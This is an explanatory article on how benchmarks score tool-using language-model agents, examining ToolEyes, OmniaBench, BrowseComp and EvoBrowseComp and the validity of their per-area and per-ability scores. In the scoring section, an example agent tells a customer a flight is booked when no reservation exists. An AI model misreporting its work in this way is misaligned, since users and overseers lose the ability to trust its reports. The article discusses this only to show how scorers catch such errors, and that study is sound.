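# Scoring language-model agents on search, personal tasks, applications and finance, and what the scores measure

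## How a benchmark tests an agent that uses tools

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The tools are outside software, such as a search engine, a calendar or a bank's payment system. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and benchmarks for agents often give a separate score for each subject area. ToolEyes, for example, has headings for information retrieval, real-time search, personal life, application manipulation and financial transactions. The meaning of such a score depends on how the test works, and most of these tests share the same few parts.

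### One task from request to answer

Suppose a user writes, "Move my dentist appointment to a day without rain." The software around the model sends it this request and a list of tools, with each tool's name, a short description and the arguments it takes. The list might include four tools, which find an appointment, list the clinic's free slots, fetch a weather forecast and move an appointment.

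The model uses the calendar through tool calls, which are structured requests made up of a tool name and arguments. The model only emits the request, and outside code carries it out and puts the result back into the conversation, according to *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The first call might be "find appointment" with the argument "dentist", which returns Tuesday at nine, at a clinic in Leeds. The model then requests the free slots and gets one each on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. It requests the Leeds forecast for those days, which is rain on Wednesday and Thursday and dry weather on Friday. A fourth call moves the appointment to Friday at two, the calendar software returns a confirmation, and the model writes its final answer to the user.

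The agent can fail even this small task in several ways. It may fetch the forecast for the user's home town instead of the clinic's, or move the appointment before checking the weather. Later calls depend on earlier results, so an early mistake tends to cause more errors.

The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory, and limits the number of steps. Anthropic's engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the harness together. Changing the harness can have a large effect on the same model's score. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline, with at most 30 actions per task. When they deleted the airline's rules from the instructions, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. When they deleted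 the shop's rules, which are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%.

The environment is the set of websites, databases and applications on which the tools act. It may be real or simulated. Real environments are awkward to test on because they change. A weather forecast differs from one day to the next, and once an agent has moved a dentist's appointment from Tuesday, the next agent no longer finds it there. Benchmark builders therefore freeze or copy the environment. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) recorded what its search tools returned at one moment and wrote those results into the tools. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, which testers can reset to the same starting point. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues) kept 33 of 369 candidate tool servers.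 It left out servers that carry records over from one query to the next, because they are hard to reset. This makes the test repeatable but leaves little room for tasks that require changing a stored record, such as moving the dentist's appointment.

Many tasks also need a person who can answer questions. If the clinic has two dry slots on Friday, the agent has to ask which one suits the user, who may work until three. A language model, called a simulated user, plays this person. In τ-bench, an older OpenAI model, GPT-4, plays the customer from a brief that the agent never sees. The brief gives the customer's identity, wishes and preferences. Yao and colleagues rewrote each brief until they were satisfied that it allowed only one correct outcome. To find the ambiguous briefs, they ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that agents rarely solved.

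Simulated customers do not behave quite like real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses τ-bench, concludes that they are unreliable stand-ins for people. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports that success rates on the shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. So if two laboratories test two agents with different simulated customers, a five-point gap between the agents may come entirely from that difference.

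### Scoring the run

When the run ends, a scorer marks it. The scorer can match the expected call by comparing the agent's tool names and arguments with those an annotator wrote down beforehand. It can match a gold answer by comparing the agent's final text with a reference answer, here "Friday at two". A state check compares the records left in the environment with those a correct run would leave. In this example, the appointment must be on Friday and the rest of the calendar unchanged. A rubric lists criteria, such as "checked the forecast for the clinic's town", and the scorer marks each as met or unmet before computing a task score. A model judge is a second language model that marks the first one's work, often using a rubric or a gold answer.

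Benchmarks mix these methods. In τ-bench, a run succeeds only if the final database is right and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer wanted, such as the size of a refund. WebArena uses a model judge when a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, such as "2h58min" and "2:58" for a travel time. Guo and colleagues give the judge the question, a reference answer and the agent's answer, and ask it for a pass or a fail. The methods can give different results for the same run. In an example from Anthropic, an agent tells the customer the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. A scorer that reads only the final message would pass this run, but a state check would fail it.

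In 2023 most tool benchmarks tested agents by checking their tool calls. *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) describes these benchmarks as giving simple one-step requests that stated every argument, and comparing the calls by fixed rules. API-Bank had 73 tools and 753 annotated calls. It counted a call as correct if the call made the same database query or change as the annotated one and returned the same result. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares calls as syntax trees, which represent a call's structure without its spacing and layout.

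Checking calls is a problem because a task can usually be done correctly in more than one way. An agent that fetches the forecast first and the free slots second does the dentist task just as well, but it fails a strict comparison with the annotated sequence. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had already made this objection about computer programs in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Two programs can do the same job with very different code, so they ran each program against tests instead of comparing it with a reference solution. WebArena applied this idea to web agents in July 2023, and τ-bench applied it to customer service a year later. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) also gives the existence of several valid paths to one goal as the reason for the final-state checks in τ-bench, its successor τ²-bench and the application benchmark AppWorld. The Berkeley leaderboard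 has since added multi-step tasks in which the agent's actions also change stored records.

Not every benchmark has moved to scoring outcomes. *UniToolCall* (2026) still matches tool names and arguments against an expected call, and under its strict rule one flawed call reduces the whole conversation's score to zero. Some researchers have also returned to checking calls because a correct outcome can follow invalid ones. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the software could execute each call at the point the agent made it. On 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, an agent built on GPT-5.4 and working from an unverified plan reached the right outcome 94% of the time, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. Invalid calls hardly matter in a weather lookup, but they can do harm of their own when a tool sends payments or changes lasting records.

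### One attempt and many

Agents vary from run to run, even on the same task. The commonest score, pass@1, is the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. Two further measures describe repeated attempts. For one task that the agent solves with probability p, and for k independent attempts, they are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds

pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed

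A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. An agent that solves a task 60% of the time has about a 1.7% chance (0.6^8) of solving it eight times in a row, and a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.4^8) of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Chen and colleagues used pass@k for code, where a programmer can generate many candidates and use tests to find one that works. Their 2021 model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with a hundred. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for tasks where a user can't keep the best of several attempts, such as rescheduling a dentist appointment.

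The true p is unknown, so testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the standard estimates are:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in six of ten runs, pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%, and pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.6 straight into the simpler formulas would give 36% and 84%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased for pass@k, so published scores normally use the longer formula.

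The power rule holds for a single task but not for a benchmark's average. In June 2024 GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61% on τ-bench's shop tasks. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives 1.9%, but the measured pass^8 was just under 25%. The measured figure is higher because some tasks are much easier than others. If a benchmark had two tasks, one that an agent always solves and one that it solves one time in five, the agent's average would be 60% and its pass^8 would be about 50%, almost all of it from the easy task. GPT-4o's result therefore suggests that it solved some shop tasks almost every time and was erratic or usually failed on a larger group. This pattern can't be distinguished from equal unreliability on every task by looking at the average alone.

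### What a score is evidence of

Researchers cannot measure skill at searching directly and have to infer it from indirect signs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a quantity a construct, a term from the social sciences. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait like personality directly, and warns that if validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

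One kind of evidence for a benchmark's validity is content validity, or how well the test covers its subject. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park leaves out most of driving, however carefully the examiner marks it. Caban raises the same concern about benchmarks of "tool use", which may test only the behaviour that a program can score easily.

Another is agreement with related measures, known as convergent validity. Two French exams from different examination boards should rank the same pupils in roughly the same order, and if they don't, at least one of them is probably measuring something besides French. A test's scores should also not agree closely with measures of unrelated skills, which is known as discriminant validity. If a mathematics exam full of long word problems ranks pupils exactly as the reading exam does, it may be measuring reading instead of mathematics.

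The last is criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts an outside result. A university entrance test has it if applicants who score well on the test also do well in their first year. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) requires this result to be external to the test and observable. For a scheduling agent, the result could be how often real users get the right appointment.

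Published benchmarks often lack such evidence. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement and separation directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks with different capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks that shared a label. The study used only single-turn tests, so its finding is a reason to check agent benchmarks but doesn't show what they measure.

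Suppose an agent scores 70% on a benchmark's search tasks and 50% on its finance tasks. This shows that the agent is better at search than at finance only if the two are distinct abilities and each score is a valid measure of its own. The 20-point gap must also come from the agent, since harder tasks or a stricter scorer in finance could produce the same gap.

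## Two meanings of "capability dimension": subject areas and abilities

Many benchmarks report separate scores for "capabilities" or "dimensions". Some of these are subject areas, meaning what a task is about, such as finance or personal life. Others are abilities that tasks in many areas require, such as planning or choosing a tool. For example, moving a dentist appointment to a dry day is a task in the area of personal life, and it requires abilities such as gathering information, planning the order of tool calls and choosing the right tools.

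Subject-area scores and ability scores support different predictions. An agent with a high score on legal tasks should do well on similar legal tasks. An agent with a high score for planning should, if the score is valid, do well at planning hospital rotas and building schedules. A developer might respond to a low legal score with more legal examples or better legal tools, and to a low planning score with practice at planning in any area.

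Some benchmarks list "capabilities" that are mostly subject areas. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists six "core agentic capabilities": game development, frontend development, backend development, code generation, research, and the use of tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. In its results from January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.5% on code generation and 81.0% on frontend development, the highest frontend score of the nine models. Frontend development also requires writing code, so the 23.5% can only describe one particular group of coding projects, not Gemini 3 Pro's general ability to write code.

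### The seven areas of ToolEyes

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ToolEyes*, used both kinds of heading and kept them apart. They tested ten models on requests from seven areas, and scored each run on five abilities. Ye and colleagues presented the work at a computational linguistics conference a year later, in January 2025. The areas are:

| Area | What the agent has to do | Example request | Tools | Requests |
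|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | Write text of the kind, format and length the user wants | Advice for a bride | 27 | 58 |
| Data understanding | Analyse data the user supplies, for example for sentiment or validity | The likely nationalities of John and Maria | 26 | 49 |
| Real-time search | Gather information with search tools and report it in plain language | Next week's weather in London | 75 | 56 |
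| Application manipulation | Run code, handle files or send messages, and so act on the outside world | Send a test email | 164 | 45 |
| Personal life | Find information on food, jobs, entertainment and the like, and make suggestions | Hotels and flights for a trip from Beijing to Seattle | 164 | 70 |
| Information retrieval | Find information in large existing databases | Whether the Harvard Art Museum has a certain publication | 150 | 54 |
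| Financial transactions | Obtain financial information and use it to answer a question or give advice | Netflix's recent daily share prices | 96 | 50 |

Ye and colleagues give totals of 568 tools and 382 requests. The request counts for the seven areas match the stated total, but the tool counts add up to 702. Application manipulation and personal life are both listed with 164 tools, and the total would be right if application manipulation had 30. One of the two 164s may therefore be a copying error, or some tools may belong to several areas.

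People who work in each area wrote the requests. They read the documentation for one small group of tools at a time and tried to cover as many of those tools as possible. The requests therefore depend on what the tools can do as well as on what users want. For example, the definition of the financial area includes looking things up and giving advice, but does not mention moving money.

The seven definitions also divide tasks by different criteria. Text generation is defined by what the agent produces, data understanding by what the user supplies, and real-time search by how fresh the information must be. Application manipulation is defined by whether the agent acts on the outside world, personal life by the user's purpose, and financial transactions by the knowledge required. One request can meet several of these criteria. For example, the benchmark puts the request for London's weather under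 real-time search but lists two weather services under information retrieval. If an agent scores differently in these two areas, part of the difference may come from how the benchmark's builders classified requests.

### The five abilities and their formulas

In each round of ToolEyes, an agent writes a short thought, the name of a tool and the arguments for that tool. Simple rules produce some of the scores. GPT-4 gives the others on a scale from 1 to 10, which the formulas treat as numbers between 0 and 1.

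Format alignment is the share of rounds in which the software can read the agent's output. If the agent takes N rounds and N_valid of them are readable, then:

format alignment = N_valid / N

The judge gives a single mark for intent comprehension, based on whether the agent's thoughts stay relevant to the request and adapt when the user adds something new.

Behaviour planning, or planning for short, is the product of two marks from the judge:

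planning = validity × integrity

Validity covers how well the agent sums up the situation, plans the next step and avoids repetition in each thought. Integrity covers grammar, logic and whether the agent corrects its own mistakes.

Tool selection combines a rule with a mark, and averages the result over the readable rounds:

tool selection = sum over readable rounds of (reality × match) / N_valid

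Reality is 1 if the tool exists and the arguments fit its documentation, and 0 otherwise. Match is the judge's score for how well the chosen tool fits the thought the agent just wrote.

Answer organisation is another product:

answer organisation = pass × quality

Pass is 1 if the agent answers within the allowed number of rounds, and 0 if it doesn't. Quality is the judge's score for the answer.

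The overall score is the plain average of the five ability scores, and each area's score is the same average for the requests in that area. So a score of 60% in finance doesn't mean that the agent solved 60% of the finance requests. It could get a good part of that score from well-formatted calls and relevant thoughts, even if many of its final answers were wrong.

The tool-selection formula has a similar weakness. Ye and colleagues compared each call with the agent's own thought instead of a fixed list, to allow for different valid orders of calls. An agent that misunderstands the user can therefore get full marks for tool selection if it picks the tool its mistaken plan requires.

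GPT-4 came first among the ten models, with 70.31% overall. It scored only 35.70% on planning, so its other four scores must have averaged about 79%. Ye and colleagues conclude that limits in the models' thinking were a substantial obstacle to using tools. But part of the gap between planning and the other scores comes from the formula. An agent that gets six out of ten for every mark scores 60% on intent comprehension, which is one mark, but 36% on planning, which multiplies two. Tool selection and answer organisation are also products, but one factor in each is a check that a competent agent usually passes, so multiplying lowers those scores much less.

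In one of the printed runs, a user asked for information about Amazon's shares. The agent called a stock-data tool and replied with the price, the company's market value and several other figures. The judge gave the agent 3 for validity, because its thoughts lacked detail, and 5 for integrity, partly because the thoughts didn't contain the figures the user wanted. These marks gave it 15% for planning, even though it answered the user in two steps. The agent's instructions limited each thought to three sentences, while the judge's instructions set higher marks for fuller summaries and more detailed plans. GPT-4's 35.70% therefore partly measures how much the model wrote about its plans.

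### Whether ToolEyes measured the five abilities separately

Across the ten models, scores for intent comprehension and planning had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that models which understand the user well also plan well. The planning score also added little to the comparison between models, because a linear fit to the intent scores accounts for about 94% of the variation in the planning scores (0.97 squared).

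This doesn't prove that understanding and planning are the same ability. Top speed and acceleration are different properties of a car, but they rise together in a sample that runs from delivery vans to racing cars. The models in ToolEyes also varied widely, with overall scores from 5% to 70%. Seven of the ten derive from LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, so they are not ten independent cases. Testing models of similar overall strength would better show whether some understand requests well but plan badly.

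The marking could also have produced the correlation. The same judge, GPT-4, read the same chain of thoughts for both scores, so a fluent chain might have raised both marks regardless of the plan's quality. Ye and colleagues checked the judge against three human annotators, who compared 200 pairs of runs. On each measure, GPT-4 preferred the same run as the annotators more than 83.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge's preferences resemble human ones, but weaker evidence that the measures are separate, because people can also let a general impression affect every mark they give.

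Another possible overlap is in the judge's instructions, which are printed word for word the same for intent comprehension and answer quality and don't mention whether the answer is accurate. If Ye and colleagues used them as printed, answer quality was a second mark for intent comprehension. The identical wording may be a printing error, since the two sets of marks differ considerably. ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v1, a small model trained to use tools, equalled or beat GPT-4 about 11% of the time on intent comprehension and about 36% of the time on answer quality.

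Output format caused a different kind of overlap. LLaMA-2-chat-70B, the largest LLaMA-2 model in the test, scored 5.29% overall, while the version a tenth its size scored 13.59%. The larger model's interactions failed completely on 91% of the test data. Ye and colleagues traced the failures to its training on conversations, which had led it to add a closing remark after a tool call. In one run, the task was to compare how often Canadians search for coffee and for milk. The model chose a search-trends tool and entered both words and the country, but then it added "Please provide your answer in the format above", and the software could not read the call.

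In that run the model had understood the request and chosen a sensible tool. But when the software can't read a call, the agent gets no result to interpret, has no new information to plan with and can't answer the user. One recurring formatting error therefore lowers the scores for other abilities and for subject areas. LLaMA-2-chat-70B scored 4.40% in financial transactions, but that score is almost no evidence of how much financial knowledge it had.

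Format also affected tool selection in other models. Vicuna-1.5-13B, another descendant of LLaMA-2, put stray backslashes into the names of tools and arguments. It averaged 51.86% on the reality check, against 63.49% for the smaller Vicuna-1.5-7B. Yet the tools it chose matched its thoughts slightly better, at 93.14% against 89.32%, so its lower tool-selection score came mostly from misspelled names. Ye and colleagues could have tested how much format affected everything else by rerunning the same models with software that removed the backslashes and closing remarks.

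### Three labels for every task in OmniaBench

In July 2026, Shen, Fu and colleagues published *OmniaBench*, a much larger benchmark with 1,431 tasks, including a challenging subset of 644. They labelled every task by area, ability and difficulty. According to *AgentOmnia* (2026), a companion paper from the Huawei Cloud team, the area label describes the task's setting and intended user, the ability label lists the skills it requires, and the difficulty label records what makes it hard.

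| Label | Values |
|---|---|
| Area | 90 broad and 354 narrow areas, spread over consumer apps, business systems and general office work |
| Ability | Information gathering; planning and decision making; tool use; state management; understanding the task; analysing data; writing and running code; handling documents; working with the user; reliability and safety |
| Source of difficulty | Ambiguous goals; similar tools or missing arguments; many structured records; evidence spread over long documents; long chains of dependent steps; conflicting information; information that emerges gradually; risky actions that need confirmation |

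The difficulty labels are useful because an area's tasks may be hard for reasons unrelated to its subject. If an agent does badly on insurance tasks, it may be weak at insurance, or those tasks may contain more conflicting records than tasks in other areas. A tester can check this by comparing insurance tasks with and without conflicting records.

In practice, the difficulty and ability labels overlap. A task whose difficulty comes from "long chains of dependent steps" is bound to require planning, which falls under the ability "planning and decision making", so low scores under both labels may come from the same failed tasks. Some abilities are also close to subject areas. Agents handle documents in many lines of work, but document handling is also a large part of office tasks.

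Each task runs in a simulated environment with its own records and, on average, 59 tools. A task usually has about ten rubric items, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. For 30 tasks with complicated procedures, a program decides whether the agent passes. Shen and colleagues tested 22 models on the challenging subset between June 29 and July 15, 2026. Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-5 came first, solving 377 of 644 tasks (58.54%), followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol with 368 (57.14%), the open model GLM-5.2 with 366 (56.83%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 364 (56.52%). Qwen3-30B-A3B came last with 9.16%. These percentages are shares of tasks solved, so they aren't comparable with the average marks in ToolEyes.

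A task in OmniaBench belongs to one area but can have several ability tags. *AgentOmnia* gives the example of a procurement request that requires task understanding, information gathering, planning, tool use and state management (keeping track of what has changed). The result counts towards all five ability scores. If an agent fails the task only because it puts two steps in the wrong order, its information gathering score falls along with its planning score.

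An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 100 tasks have the planning tag, 100 have the tool-use tag, and 80 of these are the same tasks. Each shared task adds equally to both scores, so the difference depends only on the tasks that have one of the two tags:

planning score − tool-use score = (passes on the 20 planning-only tasks − passes on the 20 tool-use-only tasks) / 100

The two scores can never be more than 20 points apart. Suppose an agent uses tools perfectly but can't plan at all. It fails all 100 planning tasks, including the 80 shared ones, and passes the 20 that need tools but no planning. It scores 0% for planning and 20% for tool use. Someone reading these scores would think the agent was bad at using tools.

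Shared tasks also make it harder to tell which abilities improved. *AgentOmnia* reports a training method that raised the pass rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the challenging subset from 9.16% to 37.11%. All ten ability scores rose, as did the scores in 76 of the 90 broad areas. The ten rises are weak evidence of ten separate improvements, because each of the 180 additional tasks the agent solved could count towards several abilities. The area scores are better evidence of broad improvement, since areas don't share tasks. They are still rough, because the subset has only about seven tasks per broad area, and one more solved task can raise an area's score.

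Shen and colleagues come closer to separating the abilities when they sort errors by cause in runs by Anthropic's Claude-Opus-4.7, which placed sixth with 54.19%. Reasoning errors made up 53.8% of the total, including 36.7 percentage points for planning poorly or splitting up the task badly and 16.5 points for breaking the task's constraints. Another 31.0% were failures of self-monitoring, mostly too little reflection or giving up too early. Errors in the tool calls themselves, such as bad formatting or redundant calls, were much less common. LLaMA-2-chat-70B showed nearly the opposite pattern in ToolEyes, where it failed mainly on format.

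Shen and colleagues conclude that current agents struggle mainly with planning, keeping to constraints and correcting course. The breakdown supports this for Claude-Opus-4.7, but other models may fail in other ways. The breakdown also doesn't show how often each ability was needed. If nearly every task requires planning and only a few require document handling, an agent that is equally good at both will still make more planning errors. Comparing the two abilities would require dividing the number of errors in each by the number of times the agent had to use it.

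### Two hard cases

ToolEyes and OmniaBench use similar headings for different kinds of category. "Information retrieval" in ToolEyes is a subject area, made up of requests to particular databases such as museum catalogues, sports results and research papers. OmniaBench uses "information gathering" for an ability, which includes finding evidence in files, tools, databases or the records of any environment.

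In one of OmniaBench's legal tasks, the agent has to review a law firm's file on a personal injury case before it may add a new piece of evidence. It has to look up the client, the lawyer and the opposing party, check whether an investigation memo is still the current version, and notice that one link in the chain of evidence points back to itself. In the printed run, the agent's first attempt to add the evidence failed because the identifier was already taken. It tried another and passed with full marks after 21 steps. A password-management task begins with finding out which devices a user trusts and which login has an unresolved breach alert. Neither task would count towards an information-retrieval area, but an agent that is bad at finding things would fail both.

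One practical way to tell an area from an ability is to change a task's subject but keep its steps. If the law firm's file becomes a patient's medical record, the area changes from law to medicine, but the abilities stay the same because the agent still has to find the current version of a document and notice that two entries conflict. The areas in ToolEyes also share steps. By its definitions, real-time search, personal life, information retrieval and financial transactions all involve finding information and passing it on to the user, so a gap between an agent's retrieval and finance scores is hard to interpret as a gap between two abilities.

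A serious objection to this test is that finding the right record often takes knowledge of the subject. An agent that doesn't know what a price-to-earnings ratio is may search a financial database badly and a museum catalogue well. In that case, "information gathering" is not one ability that carries over unchanged from area to area, and a single score for it would hide the difference. We need data to find out whether it carries over, because we can't settle this by definition. Factor analysis is designed for this purpose, since it examines how scores from different areas rise and fall together.

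A restaurant booking is harder to classify because it crosses areas as well as abilities. Suppose a user writes, "Book a table for four near my office on Friday and pay the deposit." The agent has to search for restaurants with a free table, change a record in a booking application and make a payment. The ToolEyes definitions put this task under personal life because of its purpose, under real-time search because free tables change by the hour, and under application manipulation because the agent acts on the outside world. The payment doesn't make it a financial transaction, since paying a deposit takes no specialist financial knowledge. However, the tool list includes Yelp, a restaurant review site, among the financial tools, which makes the classification less clear.

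An area score can't show which part of a task went wrong, whichever area the benchmark's builders assign the task to. Three agents might fail the same restaurant booking in different ways. One picks a restaurant that is closed on Fridays, another reserves the right table but forgets the deposit, and the third pays twice because it lost track of the first payment. Each agent's area score falls by the same amount. Tagging the whole task with several abilities, as OmniaBench does, doesn't distinguish these failures either, because all three agents lose a point on every tagged ability.

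It would be better to tag each rubric item instead of each task. Choosing an open restaurant would count towards information gathering, and paying exactly once would count towards state management. But later steps would still depend on earlier ones, as they did for LLaMA-2-chat-70B. An agent that fails to find a restaurant has no chance to pay, so a zero for payment would be misleading. To measure payment separately, a tester would have to start the agent with the table reserved and only the deposit left to pay.

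## Information retrieval and real-time search: finding, remembering and stumbling on the answer

ToolEyes distinguishes information retrieval (finding a record in a stored collection) from real-time search (finding a fact that is true at the moment of asking), but the two are hard to separate.

One test is whether the correct answer would change if the user asked the same question a year later. The answer to "What profit did Netflix report for 2024?" normally stays the same, while the answer to "What profit did Netflix report in its latest annual filing?" changes every year. The difference lies in the question, since an agent might answer both with the same tool, database and even document. A company's latest filing is a hard case because the document never changes but stops being the latest when a newer one comes out, so the agent has to find the filing and check that no newer one exists.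 Even the answer for 2024 can change, since companies sometimes correct their old accounts.

Conversely, the answer can stay the same while the collection changes. A question about a 1990s television series has a fixed answer, but an agent looking for it on the open web searches pages that change every day. A high score for "web search" may therefore come from a test in which none of the answers changed.

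### Three ways to a right answer

An agent that correctly names an obscure television series may have searched well, reading several pages and combining their information. It may instead have remembered the name from its training data and not needed to search. Or it may have found the test question and its answer on a web page during the test, which is called search-time contamination. A scorer that compares the final text with a gold answer marks all three runs as correct.

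A search score is evidence of skill at searching only if the tester has ruled out memory and leaks. A user who only wants the name of the series may not care how the agent got it, but anyone using the score as a prediction should, because remembered and leaked answers don't help with a question that nobody has asked or published before.

Testers can check for memory by running the same model without tools. If it still answers correctly, the question is a weak test of its ability to search. But this check only catches complete recall. A model may vaguely remember the answer, be too unsure to give it, and need only a single search to confirm it. It would fail without tools and pass with them, even though it relied mostly on memory. To check for leaks, testers need different methods, such as blocking certain websites and reading the record of every page the agent opened.

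### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

BrowseComp, published in 2025, is the search benchmark that AI companies report most often. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how the benchmark's 1,266 questions were written. Each writer started with the answer, which could be a person, place or thing, and built a question from several facts that together fitted only that answer. One question is about a short-lived 1990s series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father had spent over thirty years in law enforcement.

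No single page is likely to mention all three clues, so an agent can't just type them into a search engine. It may have to look up the casts of dozens of series. Once it has a candidate, it can check the clues with a few searches, and the scorer only has to compare a short name with the gold answer. One weakness of this design is that the writer knows the answer fits the clues but can't easily prove that no other series does.

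The builders kept only questions that another person could not answer within ten minutes and that OpenAI's models of early 2025 also failed. In the first tests most systems scored below 10%, and the best reached about 50%. In August 2025 Allabadi and colleagues tested one open research agent and two commercial ones, from Anthropic and Google, on 60 of the questions, and all three scored 0%. Their improved version of the open agent, which split each question into smaller ones, reached 10%.

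The top BrowseComp scores are now above 90%. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% for the new model, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. The top two scores differ by about nine of the benchmark's 1,266 questions. The random choice of questions gives each score a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so this difference is only weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Opus 5.

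The harness makes a larger difference than that. Some developers let one agent work alone, and others let several agents divide up the search. Steel.dev, a site that collects agent scores, and R&D World (2026), a research magazine, list results for both arrangements:

| Model | Date (2026) | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | 84.7% | 86.6% |
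| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 84.3% | 88.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Mythos 5 by 2.4 points when each runs as a single agent, but Mythos 5 leads by 1.1 points with several agents. Scores also depend on how long runs are handled, because an agent that reads hundreds of pages has to drop or summarise some of what it has read. According to Steel.dev, the open model Qwen3.5-397B scored 69.0% with one way of condensing its history and 78.6% when the harness discarded the whole history.

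BrowseComp's questions and answers have stayed the same since 2025, so it gets harder with each new model to rule out that the model memorized the answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, point out that some of the answers have leaked into public data, which may have been used to train later models. A score of 91.5% in late 2026 may therefore include an unknown amount of recall that a similar score in early 2025 could not have included.

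### Renewing the questions: EvoBrowseComp

Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to stop agents from answering from memory by building questions around recent events. In June 2026 they published 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. Every final answer depends on information that appeared after January 1, 2026. Some clues leading to it may be older, because the web had too few recent facts to build complicated questions from those alone.

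Three agents, all running on the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, write the questions together. A writing agent starts from a person, organisation or event recently in the news, searches the web for related facts and combines them into a question. A filtering agent checks the recent facts against other sources and throws out older facts that are too well known. A guiding agent draws the question as a graph, with each link as a step of reasoning, looks for shortcuts that would let a solver skip steps, and tells the writing agent how to change the question. The agents repeat this process at least five times for each question.

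Six models then attempted every question three times. If more than 80% of the 18 attempts gave the same "wrong" answer, the builders assumed that the question had more than one answer and removed it. They also removed questions that all six models could answer. Human checkers reviewed 400 of the remaining questions and found that 87.8% had correct evidence, unambiguous wording and an answer that followed from the evidence. About one in eight had some flaw, so even a perfect agent might not score 100%.

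The scores without tools suggest that models can't answer most of the questions entirely from memory. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 12 models, scored 46.2% in English with web tools and 9.0% without them. In Chinese, it scored 38.3% with tools and 14.0% without. The Qwen3.5 models are even better evidence, because they come in four sizes and larger models usually remember more. Their English scores with tools rose from 25.0% for the smallest to 42.0% for the largest, but all four stayed below 3% without tools. The questions were also hard for people, as six evaluators with a browser and no AI help solved 22.0% of theirs within the limit of two hours per question.

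The drop in scores from BrowseComp to EvoBrowseComp combines the effects of memory, tool limits and different questions, so it cannot show how much memory alone contributes to BrowseComp scores. GLM-5 scored 62.0% on BrowseComp and 39.2% on the English half of EvoBrowseComp, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B fell by 28 and 27 points. The BrowseComp scores come from the developers' own tests, while Wang, Wang and colleagues allowed each agent only 40 tool calls and a limited amount of text on EvoBrowseComp. Such a limit can make a large difference. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran past 40 calls on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%, compared with 38.8% of questions and a score of 34.5% at a lower setting.

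Newer models will learn the facts that the benchmark tests, so the builders plan to renew it every year. They will run the strongest models of the day without tools and remove any question that most of them answer correctly. Then they will move the starting date forward and generate new questions. Renewing the benchmark more often would take too many resources, since the first set required about 40,000 hours of GPU time and more than 120,000 searches and page visits. With annual renewal, new models still have up to a year to learn the answers, and scores from different years are hard to compare. If the best score rises from 46% to 55% after a renewal, the agents may have improved or the new questions may be easier.

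### Renewing the answers: LiveSearch

A benchmark can avoid this problem by keeping its questions and updating their answers. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for finance, where many facts change daily. (LifeSearch, with an "f", is a different benchmark, for tasks from personal life.) FinSearchComp, an earlier finance benchmark, also used a script to update some answers, but only in one of its three groups of questions.

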